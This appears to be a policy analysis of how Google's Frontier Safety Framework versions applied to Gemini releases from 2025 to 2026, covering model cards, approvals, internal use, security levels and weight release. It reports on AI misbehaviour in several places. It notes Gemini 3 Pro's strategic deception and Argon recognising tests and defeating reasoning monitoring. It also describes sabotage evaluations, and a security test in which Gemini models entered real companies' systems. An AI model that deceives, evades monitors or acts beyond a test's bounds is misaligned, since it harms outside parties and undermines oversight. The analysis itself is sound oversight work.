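Google does not say what rate would count as "very unlikely". The scenarios are artificial, so misbehaviour in everyday work may be much rarer. Still, agents that carried out 100,000 tasks a day and misbehaved in one of every thousand would cause 100 incidents a day.

Outside testers had already found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. Google could not give that answer for a model at the TCL, which by definition has enough of both to cause concern. If testers found the same propensity in such a model, Google would have to rely on its safeguards.

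Monitoring of written reasoning looked dependable for Gemini 3 Pro. Google rated 99.98% of its reasoning transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output, but warned that this legibility may be fragile. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is also readable by default, but the model can often defeat this kind of monitoring when motivated, though it then does worse on hard tasks. If that remains true, monitoring will protect better against elaborate plans that a model cannot carry out without writing its reasoning down than against simple acts of sabotage.

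Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment against the TCL, a broader assessment of the risk of losing control, and a separate alignment assessment. thezvi found that Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier models did, and that the evidence was mixed on how much this affected the results.

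## How Google has classified its Gemini releases

When Google releases a Gemini model, it usually publishes a model card, which briefly describes how it built and tested the model, and sometimes a longer safety report. These documents and press coverage show how the framework's categories applied to six models that people outside Google used between March 2025 and September 2026.

| Model | Access label | First known use outside Google, apart from evaluators | Version in force | Thresholds Google reported | Approval needed under the framework |
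|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental, then preview | 25 March 2025 | 2.0 | Cyber alert threshold | Of a response plan only |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | None in the model card | About 1 August 2025 | 2.0 | Cyber and weapons alert thresholds; weapons CCL not ruled out | Of a response plan; of a safety case only at a CCL and before general availability |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None in the safety report | November 2025 | 3.0 | Cyber alert threshold | None |
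| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Preview | Early 2026 | 3.0 | Cyber alert threshold | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Testing with partners | By July 2026 | 3.1 | None known | Unclear without test results |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted access | 30 September 2026 | 3.1 | Possibly approaching the cyber and weapons CCLs and the stealth TCL | Only if it had reached a CCL or TCL |

The last column leaves out Google's ordinary launch approval, which does not depend on the framework's thresholds. Google wrote in its 2025 model cards that Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council made release decisions. In February 2026, Google (2026) called the body that approves model releases the "Launch Review forum".

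### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published a card (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained why Google had not yet published a model card. According to TIME, she said that the model was an "experimental" release, and that Google made such releases in a limited way to collect feedback and improve the model before its production launch. She said Google would then publish a card on the safety tests it had already run. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

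The card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the documentation "meager". He suspected that Google either had not finished its safety testing before the release or had a new policy of withholding results until all users had the model. Google said that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it published a 17-page version with the results of specific evaluations.

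Google may have released the model before it had finished testing it for dangerous capabilities, which version 2.0 of the framework would have allowed. In the model card as updated on 9 May, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. Google sets its alert thresholds to allow this kind of inference. The spokesperson had mentioned development tests and "assurance evaluations" by independent staff, but not the framework's own tests, and Google did not say when it ran those.

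In testing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but no CCL. Google wrote that it was "putting in place a response plan", which included more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Under version 2.0, a governance body had to approve that plan. The public had been using the model for weeks when Google described the plan.

Google changed the model's access label more than once. Doshi called the model experimental on 3 April, and Google called it a preview in the first card. In a footnote to the May update, Google said it would now call the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and a newer version "Preview (05-06)". This was probably meant to avoid confusion, but Google had used two labels for a model whose users and abilities had not changed.

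Google repeated only some of its cyber tests for the May version and relied on the March model's results for weapons, machine learning research and deceptive alignment. This was consistent with its use of alert thresholds, because the March model had crossed only the cyber threshold.

The experimental label had no effect on approval under version 2.0, because the model had not reached a CCL. If the model had reached one, Google could have released it to the same hundreds of millions of people without an approved safety case. Version 2.0 exempted deployments that Google did not intend for production use, and Doshi's description of an experimental release closely resembles such a deployment.

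### The dispute over whether the model had been deployed

On 29 August 2025 a cross-party group of UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. The press reported 60 signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The signatories wrote that a model anyone on the internet can use is "deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever label the company gives it. They asked Google to define deployment as public access, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the government agencies and outside groups that test each model, with dates.

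Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report when the brakes fail. The comparison is a little unfair, since Google says it tested the model before release, but it fits Doshi's stated purpose for experimental releases, which was to learn from users before the production launch.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. A spokesperson said its models undergo rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and other outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google also told TIME that outside experts from Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had received the model. This disclosure, five months after the release, partly answered the third demand.

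Google also said that it had given the model to the AI Security Institute only after 25 March. In Seoul, companies had promised to test models "before deploying" them, with independent evaluators "as appropriate". The institute's tests came too late to inform the experimental release, but they could have come before deployment if deployment began with the production launch. Google could also argue that the pledge did not require a government body to take part.

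PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* accused Google of violating the "spirit" of one commitment by reporting late and "explicitly" violating another by not saying whether governments were involved in testing. The second accusation is stronger. The Seoul pledge to report publicly on a model's capabilities set no deadline, so Google could satisfy its wording with a report in late April. Google's failure to answer journalists' direct questions about government testing is harder to defend, though the pledge allowed companies to withhold some sensitive information.

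Nolan and Kahn also cited the White House commitments of July 2023, in which Google agreed to publish reports on major public releases of models more powerful than the current state of the art. The label "experimental" is a weak defence because the pledge refers to public releases, and this release was public. But the pledge apparently set no deadline, and a late report is of little use to people who want to know the risks before they use a model.

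The parliamentarians based their case on the Seoul pledges, not the Frontier Safety Framework, and their evidence does not show that Google broke version 2.0 of the framework. Google published version 3.0 less than four weeks after the letter. Version 3.0's approval rule for external deployments covered every public release the signatories had in mind, as well as private trials. Google did not connect the change to the letter, and had probably drafted much of the new version before August.

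The main complaint, however, was about publication. A rule that requires internal approval before a release does not require Google to publish a report the same day. According to Nolan, Google appears not to have published the longer report it had promised until late June, about three months after the public first used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and its safety case

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that considers several hypotheses at once, in August 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, so in this case the safety results and the model came out at about the same time. Version 2.0 of the framework was still in force. Google ran its full set of tests because Deep Think was exceptionally different from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested.

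For the weapons tests, eight internal and seven external experts worked through what an attacker with few resources would need to do at each step. They estimated that Deep Think helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Google concluded that the model had reached the weapons alert threshold and that deciding whether it had reached the CCL would require further study.

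Google added safeguards without waiting for the answer. It trained and filtered the model against dangerous requests and limited how often people could use it. An automated system also reviewed conversations and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers, who could have abusive accounts closed. Google wrote a safety case based on these safeguards and on attempts to break them, and the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before launch.

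Google said that it did this "as per the Frontier Safety Framework", but version 2.0 did not clearly require it. Google had not decided whether Deep Think was at the CCL, and the card did not say whether the launch counted as general availability. The best explanation is that Google treated an unresolved case as if the model had reached the CCL. It stated such a policy three months later in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, writing that when it cannot rule out that a model is at a CCL, it records this and applies safeguards accordingly.

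This is probably the best public evidence that Google has used its review procedure for a model that might be dangerously capable. But outsiders cannot judge the safety case, because Google described it as internal and did not include it in the card. Google wrote that the council "reviewed" the case but did not say that the council found it adequate, though the launch implies this. Google also called the external weapons and cyber results "interim" and said that external tests for deceptive alignment were still under way.

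Google does not mention use by its own employees in the card. The safeguards Google describes are mainly for customers, since account closures and usage limits would do little to restrict a researcher using an internal tool. Google tested Deep Think's research skills on machine learning tasks that take people several hours, scoring the model against human solutions. Deep Think averaged 0.96, compared with 0.73 for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said Deep Think still lagged behind human performance overall, and noted that the tasks were simpler than real research.

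Google answered "Likely no" on whether Deep Think had reached the lower research CCL. Under version 2.0, that answer did not affect internal use.

### Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro under version 3.0

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, its first major release under version 3.0 of the framework, in November 2025. It published a model card and a separate safety report that month. The report gives no access label for the model. Approval no longer depended on one, because version 3.0 covered every external deployment of a model at a CCL.

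Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of them, so version 3.0 of the framework required no approved safety case. Google wrote that its "internal decision making processes" had approved the launch but didn't name a body, although it had named the council in the Deep Think card.

Changes to the framework make it hard to compare thresholds across versions. Deep Think reached the weapons alert threshold in August, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it in November, although it scored better on some laboratory tests. Google said the updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Version 3.0 had reworded the weapons CCL, and Google had begun to estimate the additional harm a model might cause instead of looking mainly at its abilities.

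Google's evidence for its judgement included experts' findings that the model mostly saved time and offered attackers little they could not find on the web. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not report those results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the difference between the two models came from their abilities and how much from the new definition.

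The cybersecurity alert threshold provided little new information about Gemini 3 Pro, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had already reached it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges, up from 6 for the 2.5 models, so the old tests could barely measure further improvement. Google had prepared 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks, and the model solved none of them from start to finish. That is good evidence that it was below the CCL, unless the harder challenges require more capability than attackers need.

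The definition of the lower research CCL depends on the effects of past use, but Google assessed it by testing what the model could do. It gave the model five research tasks, found the score well below the alert threshold for automation, and concluded that the model could not yet substantially accelerate AI progress. This method does not require waiting for the effects of internal use, but isolated tasks provide little evidence of what a model can do as part of a company's workflows.

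Google reports that independent evaluators tested whether the model could sabotage AI research, including in simulations of Google's internal work. They found that its ability to do so had increased but that it did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step tasks. They concluded that it was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe on its own by sabotaging research "during internal deployment", and Google's experts agreed.

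This shows that Google considered the risks of internal use before or around launch, but not that anyone approved such use. The evaluators tested an earlier version of the model, and Google did not say whether its staff were already working with it. Version 3.0 of the framework did not require approval, because the model had not reached a research CCL.

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in early 2026. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI models, listed it as "Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview" in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Developers could use it through Google's APIs. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, analyzed Google's model card in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. It reports that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. It also reports that Google ran extra cyber tests because Gemini 3 Pro had reached the same threshold, and kept its safeguards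 against weapons and cyber misuse in place.

Here, too, version 3.0 required no approval under the framework. Google seems to have published less about this model than about its predecessor. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's framework page listed only Gemini 3 Pro under safety reports.

### Partner tests and restricted access under version 3.1

In July 2026 Google was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners and planned to launch it "as soon as it's ready", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). The model had already missed a June launch date. In October, United Daily News reported that Google had shelved it (*Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model*, 2026).

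Under version 3.1, these tests counted as a low-risk external deployment if the group was small and the access private. Google therefore had to test the model for dangerous capabilities before giving it to partners, unless it used the exception for trusted testers.

Google may have complied, but no public safety report on Gemini 3.5 Pro is known, and Google has little reason to publish one for a model it abandoned. If a company reports on a model only when it launches, there is no public record of trials that don't lead to a launch, even if outsiders used the model for months.

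Google did publish a safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which it first gave to a limited group on 30 September 2026. According to the passage thezvi quoted, the company could not rule out that the model was approaching two CCLs and the stealth TCL.

"Approaching" a level is a weaker finding than the one for Deep Think, where Google could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons CCL. Version 3.1 requires approval only for a model that has reached a CCL or TCL. Read literally, it did not require Google to get approval before giving Argon to its first outside users, provided Google had finished its tests beforehand. Google may have sought approval as a precaution, as it apparently did with Deep Think.

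If Argon did come close to the two CCLs, it should have crossed their alert thresholds and prompted a response plan. The stealth TCL has no alert threshold, so a warning that Argon may be near it does not trigger a set response.

Google plans to give Argon to trusted defenders and its own teams without cyber guardrails. If the model had reached the cyber CCL, Google would have needed an approved safety case for the outside defenders. It would have needed one for its own teams only if Argon had also reached a research CCL or the stealth TCL and the teams put it to high-risk use.

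### Whether anyone reviewed internal use

Google does not appear to have said when its employees first used any of these six models for AI research or security work. Without those dates, outsiders cannot tell whether the dangerous-capability tests, or any approval, came before that use.

Version 2.0 contained no approval rule for internal use, so there was no reason to expect the documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think to mention an approval. Version 3.0 had such a rule, but Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the research CCLs that would have triggered it, and nothing suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached either. Google's silence about a review of these models is therefore consistent with full compliance, and equally consistent with a voluntary review that Google chose not to mention.

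Whether the framework required approval for internal use of Argon depends on whether the model had reached the stealth TCL. If it had only come close, even the engineers' daily use needed no approval. Google's figures on code changes by AI agents show that it monitors internal use, but not whether a governance body approved that use beforehand.

The Launch Review forum might handle such approvals, since it approves model releases and in version 3.1 Google also describes internal deployments as releases. But Google described the forum two months before publishing that version, and probably had launches to customers in mind.

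The Deep Think card comes closest to establishing the order of events, since Google stated that the council had reviewed the safety case before launch. It would have been more informative about internal use if it had included the dates when the council reviewed the case and when Google's own researchers could first run the model.

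## Access settings the versions leave without a deployment review

Google's framework requires no approval before staff use a model that is dangerous only for its biological or cyber abilities, or before they develop any model further. It is unclear whether tests by outside evaluators need approval. In these settings, Google relies mainly on vetting its staff and protecting the model weights. Because much internal use needs no approval, outsiders could rarely tell whether Google had broken its rules, even if it published the date on which employees first used each Gemini model.

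### Staff use of models at the misuse CCLs

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind aimed its deployment mitigations for the misuse CCLs at "external deployments" and did not mention that an employee might misuse a model. Readers could not tell whether it had considered this.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind requires these mitigations "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". It says baseline controls, "such as background checks and access restrictions", effectively address the risk of misuse by insiders, so use by staff needs no further safeguards for now. The exclusion covers all three misuse CCLs and the weapons TCL. Google says it still monitors for future risks from insiders.

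There is a reasonable case for this, because Google knows who its employees are, can investigate or dismiss them, and has far fewer employees than users. But having fewer users lowers the risk less if they use the model without safeguards, as Google planned for some of its own teams with Gemini 4 Argon's cyber abilities. Suppose again that one person in a million would seriously try to build a weapon with a model. Google's roughly 185,000 employees would include 0.185 such people on average. A public release to 50 million users would include 50, and safeguards that stop 99% of them would let 0.5 through. Unguarded access for every employee would therefore carry more than a third of the public release's risk, with about 270 times fewer users.

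The baseline controls could make that figure much smaller. If background checks kept out nine in ten would-be attackers and only 5,000 employees could use the model without safeguards, the average would fall to about 0.0005. In this example, the access restrictions reduce the risk 37-fold, compared with tenfold for the background checks. The exclusion therefore depends heavily on how many people can use the model without safeguards, and Google does not publish a limit.

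Background checks also look at a person's past, so they can miss an employee who becomes an extremist years after joining. They don't stop a thief who has taken over an honest employee's account. Monitoring and logging requests, which Google suggested for large-scale internal use in version 1.0, could catch both. Google may well monitor staff use today, but it does not name monitoring among the controls that justify the exclusion.

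### Further development

In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google exempts "further development" from its condition on deployment mitigations at every level where the condition applies. These versions also no longer mention putting development on hold.

Google has a practical reason for the exemption, since staff could not collect the evidence for a safety case if the case had to be approved before they could work on the model. A safety case draws on tests of the safeguards, which staff cannot build or test without working on the model. They also need to run the model without refusals to find out what it can do.

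However, Google does not define "further development", even in the glossary of version 3.1. Suppose 2,000 engineers use an unreleased model to fix bugs, rate each answer, and send the ratings to the team that fine-tunes the model. This is ordinary internal use, but it also helps to develop the model. For a model at the cyber CCL, the distinction does not matter in version 3.1, because Google exempts both kinds of use. For a model at a research CCL, the distinction could determine whether Google needs approval. If collecting ratings were enough to make a use count as development, Google could exempt almost any high-risk internal deployment by adding a feedback button. It makes more sense to exempt only the work needed to improve or test the model.

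Google says it applies safety and security mitigations throughout a model's life, including during training. But no governance body has to approve the deployment safeguards it uses at that stage.

### Security wherever Google holds the weights

Google's security condition covers development. Google will accept the risk of further developing a model at a CCL only if the weights have the recommended protection or it judges their protection adequate for another reason. The condition applies in all seven settings in which Google holds the weights.

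RAND grades its levels by the attackers a company should be able to withstand. Google follows RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of concrete measures, because it expects the measures to change.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Google's examples of measures | Where Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Access management, authentication, physical security, secure storage | Misuse CCLs other than machine learning research in version 2.0; all misuse CCLs in 3.0 |
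| 2+ | Also insiders and well-resourced groups other than states | Insider risk teams, identity checks for staff with sensitive access, round-the-clock incident response | Misuse CCLs in 3.1 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Preventing any one person from reaching the weights alone, hardened infrastructure | Lower research CCL in 2.0 to 3.1 |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Isolated weights, stronger data centre security | Higher research CCL in 2.0 to 3.1 |

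Google recommends a fairly low security level for the weapons CCL because the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. Google's reasoning does not account for a more capable thief, who might steal the weights and then sell or publish them, though Level 2+ partly addresses this risk. For the cyber CCL, Google acknowledges that states might want the model, but it expects automated defences to improve and considers the downsides of stronger security too great.

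The recommendations are also flexible. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google can judge lower security adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities, which is a weak standard if other developers' security is weak. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind went further, saying that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. Google has since dropped that statement but still says its recommendations will be effective only if the whole field applies them.

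frontierrisk considered Level 2+ especially valuable because frontier AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk. In the same version, Google decided that staff use of models at the misuse CCLs needed nothing beyond its baseline controls. The two decisions are compatible if theft is the greater danger, since a stolen copy can spread and run without monitoring, whereas an employee using an internal tool leaves records. But an employee who wants instructions for a pathogen does not need to steal anything. An insider risk team might notice such a request, but only if it looks at how staff use the model as well as at who tries to copy the weights. Google does not say whether it does.

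Google lists background checks both as a baseline control and as a measure that Level 2+ adds to level 2. This may mean that everyone passes a basic check and people with sensitive access pass a stricter one.

### A test by an outside company

On 18 September 2026, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies in May, during a cybersecurity test that was meant to stay inside a simulation. Irregular, a firm that evaluates the security of AI models, ran the test. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the model stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it did no damage. Google had made sure the three companies knew. Irregular said it had fixed the known problems and added safeguards.

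*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular described the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue and said it had told the four companies in late July. The companies disclosed the breaches separately, with Google last. Google believed it did not have to disclose them because Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Gemini's restraint counts in Google's favour, and Qazinform contrasted it with Anthropic's Claude, which reportedly carried on after recognising that it had reached real companies.

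Google said that it did not consider the behaviour misalignment, and nobody appears to have misused the model. The model made a mistake in a test that Irregular had not properly sealed off, so the incident fits neither of the framework's main explanations of how a model might cause severe harm. The harm was also far less serious than the kind the framework is meant to prevent. But a more capable model could do much more damage through the same kind of mistake.

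Version 3.1 had been in force for at least two weeks when the test took place. Irregular is outside Google, and a test by one firm is small and private. The glossary's definition of a low-risk external deployment, read literally, therefore covers the test if giving an evaluator access counts as a "release".

Google does not define "release", but there are several reasons to think it would not use the word for external evaluators' access. First, Google lists external evaluations among the evidence it may consider when it assesses a model, and it conducts the full assessment before the first external deployment. If giving evaluators access were itself an external deployment, Google would have to finish assessing a new model before the evaluators could contribute. The exception for trusted testers avoids this circularity, but only if the governance function approves the evaluators' access in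 advance.

Google's wording supports the same reading. In its statement on Argon, quoted by The Indian Express, Google called the US government's early access to models "pre-release model access", although the government is outside Google. Its safety report on Argon put trusted access for defenders under safety and security mitigations, and independent external testing under the assessment of frontier risks. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, called Irregular "our training partner", according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. If the test was part of training, Google could argue that it was further development. However, one word in a press statement is weak evidence, and Xinhua called the firm a testing partner.

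The literal reading is better because an outside firm poses some of the same risks whether it is testing a model or using it. Its staff could misuse the model or lose control of it, and Google has less power over the firm's systems than over its own. But Google has not adopted this reading and could reject it without contradicting version 3.1.

Whether the two readings differ in practice depends on the model, which Xinhua and Eastern Eye call only Gemini. If it was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reached the cyber alert threshold but no CCL, Google would not have needed approval under either reading. If it was a new model that nobody outside Google had used, Google would have had to run its dangerous-capability tests first or get approval for an exception under the literal reading.

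A review might not have prevented the incident. Most of the factors Google lists for a safety case favour a private test by a specialist firm, and none concerns whether the evaluator has sealed off its systems. Google's examples for Level 2+ include sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, but those are meant to protect Google from untrusted inputs. A test like Irregular's needs a sandbox that protects everyone else from the model, and someone should check it before the model starts.

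### Contractors, sister companies and agents

Google's glossary separates releases "restricted to Google employees" from releases to outsiders, and some cases are hard to place in either group.

Suppose 1,000 people at Google can use a model that has reached the cyber CCL, and 50 of them work for a staffing agency. The release is not restricted to Google employees, so it does not meet the definition of an internal deployment. If that made it external, giving a single contractor access would be enough to require a safety case. Google probably treats contractors who work under its supervision as staff, which would be sensible if they passed the same background checks and had the same access limits. The reasons for excluding staff use would not apply to contractors who had not been checked to that standard.

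Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns the driverless-car company Waymo and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, among other businesses. Their employees do not work for Google, so a release to either company would count as external under the glossary. Google would need an approved safety case to give Isomorphic Labs a model at the weapons CCL, although the release would probably qualify as low-risk. Requiring one is good because drug chemists have legitimate uses for some of the abilities that make such a model dangerous, and their requests would be hard to tell from an attacker's. A manager who thinks of Alphabet as one company might still classify the release as internal.

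When an agent runs without a human user, no employee "receives" the model in the usual sense. For example, an automated system can start an agent every night, and the agent can finish its work before anybody reads the results. Google's definition must still cover some such agents, since automating machine learning research is one of its two examples of a high-risk internal deployment.

But Google's definitions do not depend on what an agent can reach. Suppose Google's security staff ran an agent at the cyber CCL that searched the open internet for vulnerable systems. The deployment would be internal and, like the security team's agent described earlier, might need no approval, although any mistakes would affect outsiders. The three companies in the Irregular incident were not using Gemini in that test.

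### Release of the weights

Once Google publishes a model's weights, it can no longer keep them secure. A strict security condition would therefore rule out publishing the weights of any model at a CCL. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind mentioned releasing weights only as a danger. In version 2.0, it wrote that it might adjust its recommended security levels if it judged that the benefits of an open release outweighed the risks. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, that judgement is one of the ways to meet the security condition.

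Open release lets researchers study a model closely and lets small companies adapt it without depending on Google. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding Google's model prevents little harm. Google has published the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models, but these would normally fall outside the framework because they are well behind Google's best models.

The clause waives only the security condition. An open release is an external deployment, so in versions 3.0 and 3.1 a governance function would still have to approve a safety case for a model at a CCL. An honest safety case would be hard to write, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. In the earlier example of a public release, open weights would let all 50 attackers use the model's full abilities, up from an average of 0.5. Google would have to argue that attackers could already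 do as much with another company's model, or that few people would try.

The safety case would also have to anticipate capabilities that others could add to the model. Google's list of factors includes capability improvements after the assessment, and in version 1.0 Google counted abilities that a model could gain from reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning. Google can respond to such improvements by adding safeguards to a model it hosts, but not to copies that others have downloaded.

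In versions 3.0 and 3.1 the clause applies even to the higher research CCL, although Google warns that unrestricted access to such a model "could be catastrophic" without an effective defence. Google would presumably never publish the weights of such a model, and an honest safety case would fail. But Google does not say which benefits count, how it would weigh them against the risks or who would decide. Its usual standard for deployment is an acceptable level of risk. Weighing benefits against risks could allow a large risk if the benefits were larger still, so the governance function would have to insist on the stricter standard.

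### Coverage by setting and version

The table covers models that have reached a CCL and leaves out security mitigations, which apply wherever Google holds the weights. "Misuse" and "research" refer to the two kinds of CCL in versions 3.0 and 3.1. In version 3.1, the research rule also applies to the stealth TCL. For version 1.0, the table counts the red team's check at Deployment Level 2 as a review, though Google never assigned that level to any CCL.

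| Access setting | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training and further development | Not addressed | Not addressed | Expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |
| 2. Testing by outside evaluators | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Review required if access counts as a release |
| 3. Ordinary use by staff | Safeguards named without review | Safeguards named without review | Misuse: not addressed. Research: review required if large-scale | Misuse: expressly excluded. Research: not addressed |
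| 4. Internal AI research or security work | Safeguards named without review | Safeguards named without review | Misuse: not addressed. Research: review required if large-scale | Misuse: expressly excluded. Research: review required |
| 5. Release to trusted testers | Review required at Level 2 only | Safeguards named without review | Review required | Review required |
| 6. Public preview or experimental release | Review required at Level 2 only | Safeguards named without review | Review required | Review required |
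| 7. General availability | Review required at Level 2 only | Review required | Review required | Review required |
| 8. Release of the weights | Not addressed | Review required if intended for production use | Review required | Review required |
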